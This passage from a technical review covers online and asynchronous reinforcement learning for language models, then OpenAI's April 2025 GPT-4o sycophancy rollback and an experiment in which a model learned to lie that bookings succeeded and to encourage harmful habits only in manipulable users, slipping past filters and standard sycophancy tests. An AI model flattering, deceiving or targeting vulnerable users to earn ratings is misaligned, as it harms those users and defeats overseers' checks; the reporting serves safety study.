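Only this fourth algorithm achieved the tenfold saving. Periodic and plain online training also beat offline training but did not match it, according to The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*. Asghari and colleagues plot the curves for both schedules but don't state how many comparisons either one saves.

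The gap between the plain online and information-directed curves is a fairly good measure of the gain from choosing pairs, because the two algorithms differ in little else. The information-directed algorithm also used a larger network for its main score, but the same change had not helped the other algorithms.

The schedule's effect is harder to isolate. The offline and periodic algorithms use the same training method, so the gap between them mostly reflects newer answers and comparisons. The online algorithm adds the nudge, trains on the best and worst of 16 answers, and continues from its latest weights instead of restarting. The team also tuned each algorithm separately by trial and error. Any gap between periodic and online training therefore reflects all of these differences as well as the shorter interval.

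### Earlier comparisons of schedules

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta had isolated one part of the schedule more carefully in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how many training steps passed before the copy of the model that writes the answers received the newest weights. They kept the source of the rewards fixed, with a program checking answers to maths problems and an existing reward model scoring answers to general instructions.

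| Steps between weight transfers | Accuracy on Math500 | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| No transfers (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| 100 | 58.9% | Not reported |
| 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| 5 | Not reported | 78.7% |
| 1 (online) | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Math500 is a set of maths problems, and AlpacaEval uses another model, here GPT-4, to judge answers to general instructions. Offline training did clearly worse on both. The other schedules showed no steady trend, and in maths a transfer every 100 steps worked as well as one after every step. Most of the benefit of fresh answers therefore didn't require continuous updates, at least with DPO, which doesn't assume that the current policy generated the data. The reward never changed, so the experiment could not show how often to update a reward model.

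Tang and colleagues found that training on fresh answers helps even when they bring no new information about preferences. They gave the same comparisons to an offline and an online method. The offline method trained the policy on them directly. The online method used them to train a preference model, which then judged the policy's new answers. A larger model replaced the human rater. The online method did better on all four datasets at the same distance from the starting policy.

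They then saved every answer from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them. On most of the datasets this barely improved on offline training, even though the answers were the same as in the online run. Training apparently works better when the answers are close to those the policy is currently generating. Light shuffling did no harm, which fits Meta's result. But with a simpler method that only trains the policy to imitate the better answer in each pair, the shuffled answers worked about as well as online training.

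The preference model stayed fixed, and its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original data. DeepMind's online algorithms address both problems because each batch contains new answers and new choices by the rater.

Human raters also preferred the output of online training in an experiment with Google's PaLM 2 models. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary offline DPO with a version in which a large model judged two new answers at every step. People preferred the online version's summaries of forum posts 64% of the time and the offline version's 8% of the time, and the rest were ties.

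But the two versions also had different judges, because the offline one learned from stored human comparisons. When the online judge was as small as the policy, people rated the online version's summaries 3.41 out of 5 for quality on average, compared with 3.46 for offline DPO and 3.95 for the online version with the large judge. Much of the online advantage seems to come from the larger judge. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* raises a similar doubt about whether the gains credited to reinforcement learning from AI feedback come from that step. The choice of judge can't explain the differences between DeepMind's four algorithms, which all had the same one.

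The studies differ on whether online training needs a reward model. Guo and colleagues got better results without one, while DeepMind's online attempts without one beat offline training but did clearly worse than the full algorithm. The number of judgements probably explains the difference. Guo and colleagues estimated that a visible change in behaviour took about 256,000 samples, which is practical if a model judges them all. When human choices are scarce, a reward model can apply what it learned from one comparison to many other answers.

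### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also predict that their algorithm would need only one million comparisons to match offline training on a billion. They did not run either experiment. The figure comes from fitting each algorithm's win rate after n comparisons to the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

which equals 50% at n = a and approaches 100% as n grows. The exponent b determines how quickly the remaining shortfall shrinks.

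If the information-directed algorithm has exponent b₁ and offline training has b₂, the saving grows in proportion to n^(b₁/b₂ − 1). For it to rise from tenfold at 20,000 comparisons to a thousandfold at a million, b₁ must be about 2.2 times b₂. A ratio of 1.8 would give a saving of about 230-fold at a million, and a ratio of 2.5 about 3,500-fold. The thousandfold estimate is therefore sensitive to modest errors in the fitted exponents, and it requires extrapolating the offline curve to 5,000 times the range of the data.

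The curve also assumes that the win rate approaches 100% as the number of comparisons grows. But no policy can win every comparison when people disagree about which answer is better.

### Limits of a simulated rater

The same Gemini-based program supplied both the training choices and the final win rates, so a policy that learned to exploit one of the program's flaws would also get a higher win rate. The study had no separate human evaluation, which would have revealed such exploitation.

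The program's preferences also never changed. Real users' preferences shift, so an online algorithm might have a larger advantage with them because it could adapt sooner. But choosing pairs by uncertainty might make some shifts harder to detect. Once the heads' predictions agree about a kind of answer, the algorithm rarely selects it for feedback again, even if people have since changed their minds.

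Nobody in the experiment tried to mislead the system. In a live product such as Cursor, whose coding models train on users' responses, some users might choose the worse answer on purpose. Each choice affects both models within one batch, and the algorithm selects the pairs where a choice is most informative, so a dishonest rater could do more damage.

DeepMind counted comparisons but did not measure computation or time. The online algorithm generates 32 answers for every comparison, while offline training needs about four. The online algorithm also has to wait for the rater after each batch. If people took ten minutes to judge 64 pairs, 3,125 batches would take about 22 days of continuous work, whereas an offline team could send out all 200,000 pairs at once. At ten minutes per batch, the information-directed algorithm would match offline training's win rate in about 52 hours, so it could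 still be practical if raters were always available.

Other researchers would struggle to reproduce the results, because the prompts are internal to the company and Asghari and colleagues deliberately left out necessary details. Later work hasn't settled how well such methods work with human raters either. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) also tries to get more from a limited number of expert judgements, but its expert is another model, Claude Opus 4.5.

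In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (May 2026), Gauthier, Bach and Jordan raise a more basic concern about retraining a reward model on the policy's own answers. They argue that the policy finds answers the reward model overrates, and that these answers then shape the data for the next reward model, so retraining can reinforce the error instead of correcting it. This collapse concerns what the reward model learns, unlike the one the nudge prevents.

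Their remedy lowers the reward for answers that the reward model probably overrates. Nobody knows the true quality of a new answer, so they estimate the reward model's error by comparing its last two versions. If the latest update lowered an answer's score, the old score was probably too high, and the policy gets less reward for that answer. In a test with a one-billion-parameter Llama policy, a judge model preferred the corrected policy in 242 cases and the ordinary one in 201, with 374 ties. A version that used the simulated rater's true preferences did better, winning 440 to 256.

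In smaller simulations, Gauthier and colleagues found that this failure was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences. DeepMind's reward model was also much smaller than the rater whose preferences it had to predict, yet the win rate kept improving. Frequent updates may have kept its errors small, or 200,000 comparisons may have been too few for the failure to appear.

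## Training on answers from older versions in asynchronous reinforcement learning

DeepMind's online algorithm has to finish one batch before it starts the next. This wastes a lot of processor time when a language model learns to solve maths and programming problems by writing long chains of reasoning, because some answers take far longer than others. Slides for *AReaL*, a training system from Tsinghua University and Ant Research, describe a batch in which one answer takes two hours and the rest take ten minutes. If the batch has 64 answers, each on its own processor, the processors are idle for about 90% of those two hours on average.

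Asynchronous reinforcement learning avoids the wait by generating answers and training at the same time on separate processors, but the policy then trains on answers from older versions of itself. In most of the experiments below, a program scores the answers, for example by comparing a result with the correct one or running tests on code. These rewards don't go out of date, so the experiments show the effect of old answers without the added effect of an old reward model.

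### Why more processors don't remove the wait

Each token of an answer depends on the ones before it, so two processors can't each write half of the answer at the same time. In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, a survey of these training systems, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) say that this step-by-step generation takes up most of the running time.

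GPUs are also inefficient unless they generate many answers at once. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) measured the total generation speed of a seven-billion-parameter model on one GPU and found that it rose almost linearly with batch size, up to 128 answers. Spreading a small batch over twice as many GPUs therefore hardly shortens the time needed to generate it.

The slowest answers often contain the reasoning that hard problems need, so training without them would favour problems with short solutions. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest 1% of answers in its data were more than ten times as long as the median.

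A common compromise is to generate several batches of answers with one version of the model and then train on them in turn. With 32 batches, the first comes from the current version when the trainer uses it, and the last comes from a version 31 updates behind. In experiments by Piché and colleagues with 1,024 answers per batch, training was stable with 32 batches per round but diverged with 64.

### How AReaL limits staleness

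In *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), three-quarters of the GPUs generate answers and the rest train. The two groups work as follows:

1. The generating machines write answers continuously and start a new one whenever the system allows it.
2. A separate service scores each finished answer.
3. The scored rollout goes into a pool.
4. The trainer takes a batch from the pool, oldest first, updates the policy and discards the batch.
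5. The generating machines load the new weights.

Without a limit, generation could run far ahead of training. Most systems therefore set a bound, K, on staleness. If version w wrote a rollout and the trainer has reached version v, the trainer may use the rollout only if

v − w ≤ K.

Suppose a rollout takes 40 minutes, the trainer makes a new version every 5 minutes, and the finished rollout waits 10 minutes in the pool. If version 100 starts the rollout, the trainer is at version 108 when the rollout finishes and version 110 when it is used, so the rollout is ten versions old. With K = 8, the trainer could use the rollout only if it didn't wait in the pool. With K = 4, even without that wait, the trainer would have to slow down to one version every ten minutes or discard the rollout. A tight bound therefore brings back some of the idle time that asynchronous training was meant to remove.

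AReaL calls its limit η and applies it by restricting how many rollouts can start. If the trainer is at version i and uses B rollouts per batch, the Nth rollout can start only if

⌊(N − 1)/B⌋ ≤ i + η,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With B = 512, i = 10 and η = 4, the system can start 7,680 rollouts in total. The trainer has already used 5,120 of them, so at most 2,560, or five batches, are in progress or waiting. If they enter training in order, the last batch will be four versions old. With η = 0, only one batch can be outstanding, and training is synchronous.

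This formula alone doesn't limit the age of every rollout, because a very long one can remain unfinished while the trainer uses shorter ones that started later. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, make the same point about a similar threshold in their experiments.

### A separate anchor for clipping

Even a few versions of staleness can cause trouble for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method OpenAI Five used. For each token, u is the importance ratio between the policy in training and the version that wrote it. A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected. PPO maximises

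min(uA, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where clip keeps u between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, PPO stops raising the probability of a good token once it is 20% above the old value. This keeps any one step from changing the policy too much.

The limit works badly when the old probability comes from a model several versions back. Suppose that version 100 gave a useful token a probability of 0.10, and later updates raised it to 0.15. The ratio is already 1.5, so a rollout from version 100 can't raise the probability further. If the token had been harmful, the rollout could still lower its probability towards 0.10. Once the ratio is past the limit, clipping therefore blocks only changes that would move the probability further from version 100's.

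Fu and colleagues avoid this by separating the version that wrote the data from the version that serves as the anchor for clipping. Their objective for each token is

(π_anchor / π_old) × min(uA, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), with u = π / π_anchor.

Here π is the token's probability under the policy in training, π_old is its probability under the version that generated it, and π_anchor is its probability under the policy just before the current training step. In the example, the first factor is 0.15/0.10 = 1.5, which corrects for the fact that an older version generated the token. The ratio u starts at 1, so the token's probability can now rise from 0.15 to 0.18 before clipping stops it.

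Older work used a moving average of past weights as the anchor. AReaL uses the latest weights because keeping an average of a large model's weights would take too many computing resources. It only has to recompute the token probabilities when each batch arrives.

### AReaL's accuracy and speed

The team tested both measures by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems for 250 steps at several staleness limits. Before training, the model solved 29.3% of AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition.

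| Staleness limit, η | AIME 2024, ordinary PPO | AIME 2024, separate anchor | Math500, ordinary PPO | Math500, separate anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0% | 42.0% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| 1 | 41.8% | 42.1% | 89.9% | 89.8% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 41.8% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| 4 | 23.3% | 42.2% | 66.9% | 89.5% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 41.0% | 87.8% | 89.2% |
| 16 | 35.8% | 38.7% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| None | 34.0% | 36.9% | 87.1% | 88.1% |

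With the separate anchor, accuracy hardly changes up to a limit of 8, then falls on AIME. Ordinary PPO loses about six points on AIME at a limit of 8. It collapses at a limit of 4, probably because of one bad run, since it did better at every higher limit. Differences of about a point on AIME mean little because the score comes from only 32 attempts at each of 30 problems.

The team also compared training times with those of two synchronous systems, a version of AReaL and the widely used veRL. The veRL times are estimates based on its measured speed.

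| Model and task | Synchronous AReaL | veRL | Asynchronous AReaL | Accuracy, synchronous and asynchronous AReaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, maths | 41.0 hours | 33.6 hours | 14.8 hours | 42.0%, 42.2% |
| 7 billion, maths | 57.7 hours | 52.1 hours | 25.4 hours | 63.0%, 63.1% |
| 14 billion, code | 48.8 hours | 44.4 hours | 21.9 hours | 56.7%, 58.1% |
| 32 billion, code | 51.1 hours | 46.4 hours | 31.1 hours | 61.2%, 61.0% |

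Fu and colleagues advertise a speedup of up to 2.77 times, which comes from comparing against their own synchronous system in the first row. Compared with veRL, which was faster than that system, the speedup is between 1.5 and 2.3 times, which still saves a lot of time for roughly the same accuracy.

### New weights in the middle of an answer

When the trainer produces a new version of the model, many answers are still unfinished. AReaL and PipelineRL briefly pause generation, load the new weights and continue from the same token. One answer can therefore contain text from several versions, just as OpenAI Five could use many versions in one game.

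In the 40-minute example, version 100 writes for the first five minutes, version 101 for the next five, and so on until version 107 writes for the last five. When version 110 trains on the answer, the first tokens are ten versions old and the last are three. If each version writes equally many tokens, the average age is 6.5 versions instead of 10.

The importance ratio remains valid when different versions of the model write parts of the same answer, because the system records each token's probability as it is generated and the correction needs only that number. Fu and colleagues prove that such an answer is equivalent to one from a single policy that behaves differently at different points in the text.

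When a model's weights are updated mid-answer, its cache still holds intermediate results that the old weights computed for the text so far. AReaL recomputes these results, which takes time, while PipelineRL keeps them. Piché and colleagues tested keeping the old cache with answers that spanned up to 32 updates. Doing so only slightly increased the KL divergence from answers written entirely by the newest version. Answers written by several versions were also closer to the newest version's answers than those written entirely by an old version.

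To measure how useful old data remain, they used the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / (N Σw²),

where w is the importance ratio of each of N samples. It equals 1 for fresh data. In the earlier example with long and short chat answers, 80 answers had a ratio of 0.625 and 20 had a ratio of 2.5, which gives 0.64. Those 100 old answers are worth about 64 fresh ones.

PipelineRL's oldest tokens were about 50 updates behind, more than in any conventional run. But most of its tokens were much newer, so its effective sample size was similar to a conventional run's with eight batches per round. It reached the same reward about twice as fast as a conventional run with 32 batches per round. The factor of two is approximate because the team simulated the conventional runs on fewer GPUs and estimated their speed on the full cluster.

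*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) also found that PipelineRL consistently beat a method that alternated between generation and training. The choice of method affected both the speed of training and the final performance it approached. Staleness limits of 4 and 8 worked equally well.

### Keeping old versions running

DORA, from the Chinese company Meituan, lets each version finish the answers it started. When a new version arrives, some processors keep running the old one, and the rest switch to the new one for new prompts. As the old version's answers finish, DORA moves the unfinished ones onto fewer machines. It can move their cache too, because the old version's weights haven't changed.

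DORA keeps a window of at most K model versions and removes the oldest only after all its answers have been used in training. This strictly limits how stale answers can be, but a very slow answer can hold up training.

With a 32-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs, DORA processed 2.12 times as many tokens per second as synchronous training. It was only 1.11 times as fast as a system that updated weights mid-answer and recomputed the cache, so most of the gain doesn't depend on generating each answer with a single version of the model. Hu and colleagues also compared bounds of 1 and 3 over 100 training steps. Rewards stayed close to those of synchronous training with both bounds, but rose somewhat more slowly with a bound of 3.

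Meituan also used DORA to train LongCat-Flash-Thinking, a model with roughly 500 billion parameters, on 4,096 processors. Generation for maths was 3.6 times as fast as in synchronous training, and it was up to 6.2 times as fast for agents, whose answers were the longest and varied the most in length.

### Waiting for an agent's tools

An agent also has to wait for the software it works with. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) timed the training of an agent that fixes bugs in code. An ordinary step took 366 seconds on average, with only 54% of that spent writing text and another 15% spent starting the test environments. When some environments failed, the average step took 513 seconds. In the team's production runs, such failures occurred about once every ten steps.

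RollArt runs each rollout independently, so a broken environment delays only its own rollout. It also assigns different parts of the work to different hardware. Agents that take many short turns spend more time reading earlier text, so they run faster on GPUs with more computing power, while agents that write long answers benefit more from fast memory.

Steps in RollArt were 2.05 times as fast as in a synchronous system, 1.35 times as fast as in one that always trained one version behind, and 1.31 times as fast as in AReaL. Since the last two systems were already asynchronous, RollArt's gains over them must come largely from its other improvements. Alibaba also ran RollArt for a week on over 3,000 GPUs to train a model for its coding product, Qoder. The run shows that RollArt can operate at scale, but it doesn't isolate the effect of staleness on the model.

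### Staleness from writing and from waiting

A rollout can become stale while the model is writing it or while it waits in the pool. Li and colleagues measure these two kinds of staleness separately, using the average age of the rollout's tokens. In the 40-minute example with mid-answer updates, the tokens are 4.5 versions old on average when the model finishes the answer. The ten-minute wait adds two versions, for a total of 6.5.

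Waiting in the pool is easier to avoid. If the generating machines produce answers faster than the trainer can use them, the pool grows, and the extra answers get older without making training any faster. The team's method, PACE, rejects some of them. If the pool holds 120 finished answers and the target is 90, PACE aims to reject 30 of the 120, or 25%, and smooths this rate over time.

Rejecting the oldest rollouts would mostly remove long answers, which often come from harder problems. PACE therefore checks how much the policy's probabilities for the text have changed since it was written. Its score for each rollout is

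waiting staleness + F × writing staleness,

where F is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the probabilities have changed more. The rollout in the example scores 2.45 if F is 0.1 and 6.05 if F is 0.9, and PACE rejects the rollouts with the highest scores.

The table gives average accuracy on six maths tests.

| Method | Eight-billion model, maths only | Four-billion model, maths with a code tool |
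|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
| Asynchronous, no rejection | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| Reject by writing staleness, weighted by F | 36.2% | 44.2% |
| Reject by total age | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| PACE | 41.3% | 47.9% |

Rejecting answers by total age achieved more than half of PACE's improvement over unfiltered training when the model had no tool, and nearly all of it when the model had one. On maths alone, ignoring the time spent waiting eliminated the benefit. In a separate test, a PACE step took 28 seconds, compared with 26 for ordinary asynchronous training and 97 for synchronous training.

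Each score is a run's best evaluation in its first 300 steps, so all of them are somewhat inflated. Fresher data can't explain why PACE beat synchronous training, so the difference may be due to chance or to how rollouts were selected.

### Correcting the value of an old answer

The importance ratio corrects how much each token counts, but the estimate of the token's value can still be out of date. For example, an old version might begin a proof well and then make an algebra mistake. The failed result lowers the estimated value of the good beginning, even though the current policy might finish the proof correctly. *COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by another team with members at Meituan, calls this "advantage staleness".

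COPC uses a second model, the critic, to predict the final reward after every token. In the experiments, a token's advantage is the change in that prediction at that token plus the changes at all later tokens. COPC multiplies each later change by its token's importance ratio, which is kept within fixed limits.

For example, suppose the critic's prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.6 when the old version chooses a good first step, then falls to 0.2 after the algebra mistake, and the final reward is 0. The changes are +0.1, −0.4 and −0.2, so the usual advantage of the first step is −0.5. If the current policy is half as likely to make the mistake, the ratio for that step is 0.5. With a lower limit of 0.8, COPC multiplies the −0.4 by 0.8 to get −0.32, and the advantage becomes −0.42. Without limits on the ratio, the advantage would be −0.3, but very large ratios could make the estimates erratic.

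COPC also leaves a token out of the policy update if that token's own ratio is too far from 1. In tests at staleness levels of 8, 12 and 16, loosening the limits on the value correction helped when the limits on the token weights were tight and hurt when they were loose.

With a four-billion-parameter model and maths tools, COPC averaged 50.3% on five tests, compared with 48.3% for AReaL's method and 43.6% for ordinary asynchronous PPO. Without the value correction, COPC scored 48.1%. On search questions with a three-billion-parameter model, COPC scored 44.6%, compared with 41.8% for AReaL's method. Most of the other asynchronous methods collapsed late in training in this setting.

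Hu and colleagues also raised the staleness from 8 to 64 steps and found similar final accuracy on AIME 2025. This is the most encouraging result for very old data, but it comes from one maths test and one fairly small model. COPC's steps were about 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO's.

### How much staleness is harmless

| System | Staleness in the test | Correction for old data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
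| AReaL | 1 to 16 versions, or no limit | Importance ratio and a separate anchor | Little loss up to 8 |
| PipelineRL | Up to about 50 updates for the oldest tokens | Importance ratio, capped at 5 | Learned as well per sample as conventional runs with 8 or 16 batches per round |
| DORA | Bounds of 1 and 3 | Ordinary clipping | Slower learning at 3 |
| PACE's preliminary test | Limits up to 8 | Ordinary clipping | Slower early learning, especially at 8 |
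| COPC | 8 to 64 steps | Token weights and value estimates | Similar final accuracy |

The type of correction is the most likely reason for these differences. The two systems with ordinary clipping had trouble at low staleness, and AReaL's comparison shows that changing the anchor can prevent much of the loss in performance. A team that copies AReaL's limit of 8 without its objective would therefore probably get worse results. *Stale but Stable* (2026) adds that no single clipping limit suits every token, because a tight limit prevents learning from most of the data and a loose one lets the stalest tokens change the policy too much. The paper proposes adjusting the limit to the staleness of the data.

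The studies also measure staleness differently. AReaL counts versions, each of which can include several smaller updates, while PipelineRL counts every update. In PipelineRL, an answer as a whole is less stale than its oldest tokens. The same number of updates can also change one policy more than another, depending on the learning rate and the stage of training.

Some of the disagreement may come from when the teams measured the effect. The preliminary test for PACE measured early learning, as OpenAI Five's staleness tests did, while AReaL's table shows accuracy at the end of training. A run that starts slowly can catch up. Runs can also start well and fail late, as other methods did in COPC's search experiment, and DORA's 100-step comparison might have missed such a failure.

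The task and the model matter too, but the experiments don't separate their effects. COPC used a Llama model for its search experiment and a Qwen model for its maths experiment. To settle how much staleness is safe, researchers would need to train the same model on several tasks with each correction, and repeat every run.

### Thousands of versions in training, one on release

All these systems update continuously within a training run, but users don't necessarily receive continuous updates. AReaL's smallest model went through 250 versions in 14.8 hours, or about one every three and a half minutes, so a rollout eight versions old was less than half an hour old. At one version every five minutes, a week-long run would produce about 2,000 versions, and the developer might release only the last.

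The public may then wait months for the next model. The two technical reports on LongCat-Flash-Thinking that Hu and colleagues cite are from September 2025 and January 2026. Between releases, the deployed weights can stay the same however quickly the training system replaces its own versions. The bound K limits the age of the training data and has no effect on the age of the model people use.

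## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. The update had done well in most of its tests. OpenAI thinks one likely cause of the sycophancy was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

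### From release to rollback

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared soon after the rollback, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed three days later with more detail.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed the release |
| Sunday, April 27 | Concluded that the model was not behaving as expected, and changed its system prompt late that night |
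| Monday, April 28 | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Published its first account |
| Friday, May 2 | Published its second account |

Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary, cites a test reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

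The system prompt is part of the strategy layer, so OpenAI could change it overnight to reduce the harm. Replacing the weights took another day. OpenAI could do this so quickly because it had a recent version it trusted.

### How the new reward may have tipped the balance

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each one, it separately tests many small changes to training, combines them into one model and evaluates that model before release. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores every answer with several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

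The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used, and incorporated fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer more agreeable answers.

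OpenAI did not publish the weights of its signals, but an invented example shows how two changes that are harmless separately can together favor flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the ratings signal scores them 0.6 and 0.9. One change gives the ratings signal 30% of the total weight and leaves the rest to the primary signal. Another, meant to make the assistant warmer, raises the flattering answer's primary score to 0.6. The frank answer still scores higher after either change alone, but after both, the flattering answer leads by 0.69 to 0.67.

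| Changes | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Ratings signal only | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Warmer primary signal only | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Training favours the frank answer in the first three cases and the flattering answer in the last, so a team that tested each change separately would see nothing wrong.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report results from training the same model without the ratings signal, so how much the signal contributed is unknown. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier research for mostly observing that sycophancy rose after training, without separating the effect of the reward from that of the training method.

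### What the tests measured

The combined model did well in offline evaluations, which cover maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing.

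None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of its release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had to weigh good test results against a few experts' negative impressions, and it released the model.

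The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just started to reward the model for good ratings. A model that earned them through flattery would do better in both training and the test. DeepMind's experiment with a simulated rater had the same weakness. The test was also poorly suited to detecting effects that build up over time, and OpenAI admitted in its first account that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

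The update was a batch release, and OpenAI used the time set aside for testing, but it had changed the reward without changing the tests to match. More time with the same tests would probably have led to the same decision. A team that adds a reward needs to ask what behaviour could earn it undeservedly, and test for that behaviour with a different measure.

Faster updates would not have removed this problem and could have made it harder to notice. The April model differed enough from its predecessor that testers sensed a change and users complained within days. If the same change had been spread over fifty small updates, each version might have seemed much like the last.

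### What OpenAI promised to change

In its second account, OpenAI announced several changes to its release practice:

- treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests look good and the evidence is only qualitative
- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process
- give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing
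- improve offline evaluations and A/B tests
- let volunteers try some models in an early "alpha" phase
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

The first account had also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback, and to let users personalise ChatGPT more.

Neither account included a deadline or a measure of success. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI announces its updates, but they can't easily tell how much weight testers' doubts carry in its internal decisions. The public record therefore shows what OpenAI promised more clearly than how fully it changed its practice in 2025 and 2026.

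Sycophancy remained a problem for OpenAI after the rollback. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) mentions lawsuits against the company over cases of serious harm linked to sycophancy, including suicide, and a backlash from users who had come to depend on GPT-4o. It does not connect these cases to the April update specifically.

More personalisation may also work against the other remedies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on messages that invited them to agree when they shouldn't. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. OpenAI had noticed that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

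### Training a model to manipulate a few users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested what a model might learn from user ratings if some users rewarded harmful answers. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that had already been through safety training, in repeated rounds:

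1. The latest policy talks to simulated users.
2. Another language model plays the users and rates the answers from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of the conversations stand in for thumbs-up, and the bottom sixteenth for thumbs-down. From 160 conversations, that makes ten of each.
4. Training makes answers like the first group more likely and answers like the second less likely, and the next round begins.

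The training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, suits such ratings because it does not need two answers to the same prompt.

In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot to approve of habits such as gambling or drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued.

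At first, all the simulated users rewarded such answers. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made most users reward good advice and left a minority who could be manipulated into rewarding bad advice. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The model could tell the groups apart because each conversation began with notes about the user, much like a chatbot's memory. The notes described manipulable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and other users as independent. In a later test with equal numbers of both groups, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for manipulable users and blue for the rest, and the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. In another test, both groups started with identical messages, so the model had to rely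 on how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with manipulable users and 20% of those with others.

Harmful encouragement can raise a model's average rating if only manipulable users receive it. Suppose it raises a manipulable user's rating by three points and lowers anyone else's by three. If 2% of users are manipulable, encouraging everyone lowers the average rating by 2.88 points, while encouraging only the 2% raises it by 0.06. An A/B test based on average ratings would show the targeted encouragement as a small improvement.

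### Why the remedies fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing safety data, including comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers, into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one with written principles and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings. But the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

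This was partly because the filter missed subtle steering. But in the therapy setting, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, and the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training. When only 2% of users were manipulable, the trained model's scores matched the original model's. Adding safety data improved some scores without making the model much safer. The sycophancy evaluations OpenAI promised could therefore catch a model that flatters everyone but miss one that flatters only certain people. To find targeted behaviour, testers need conversations that contain the cues the model has learned to respond to.

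The experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Language models played all the users, the booking system failed every time, and in some conversations users who took harmful advice then had a good experience. Williams and colleagues also found similar increases in harmful behaviour when they trained Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

### Later experiments with user approval

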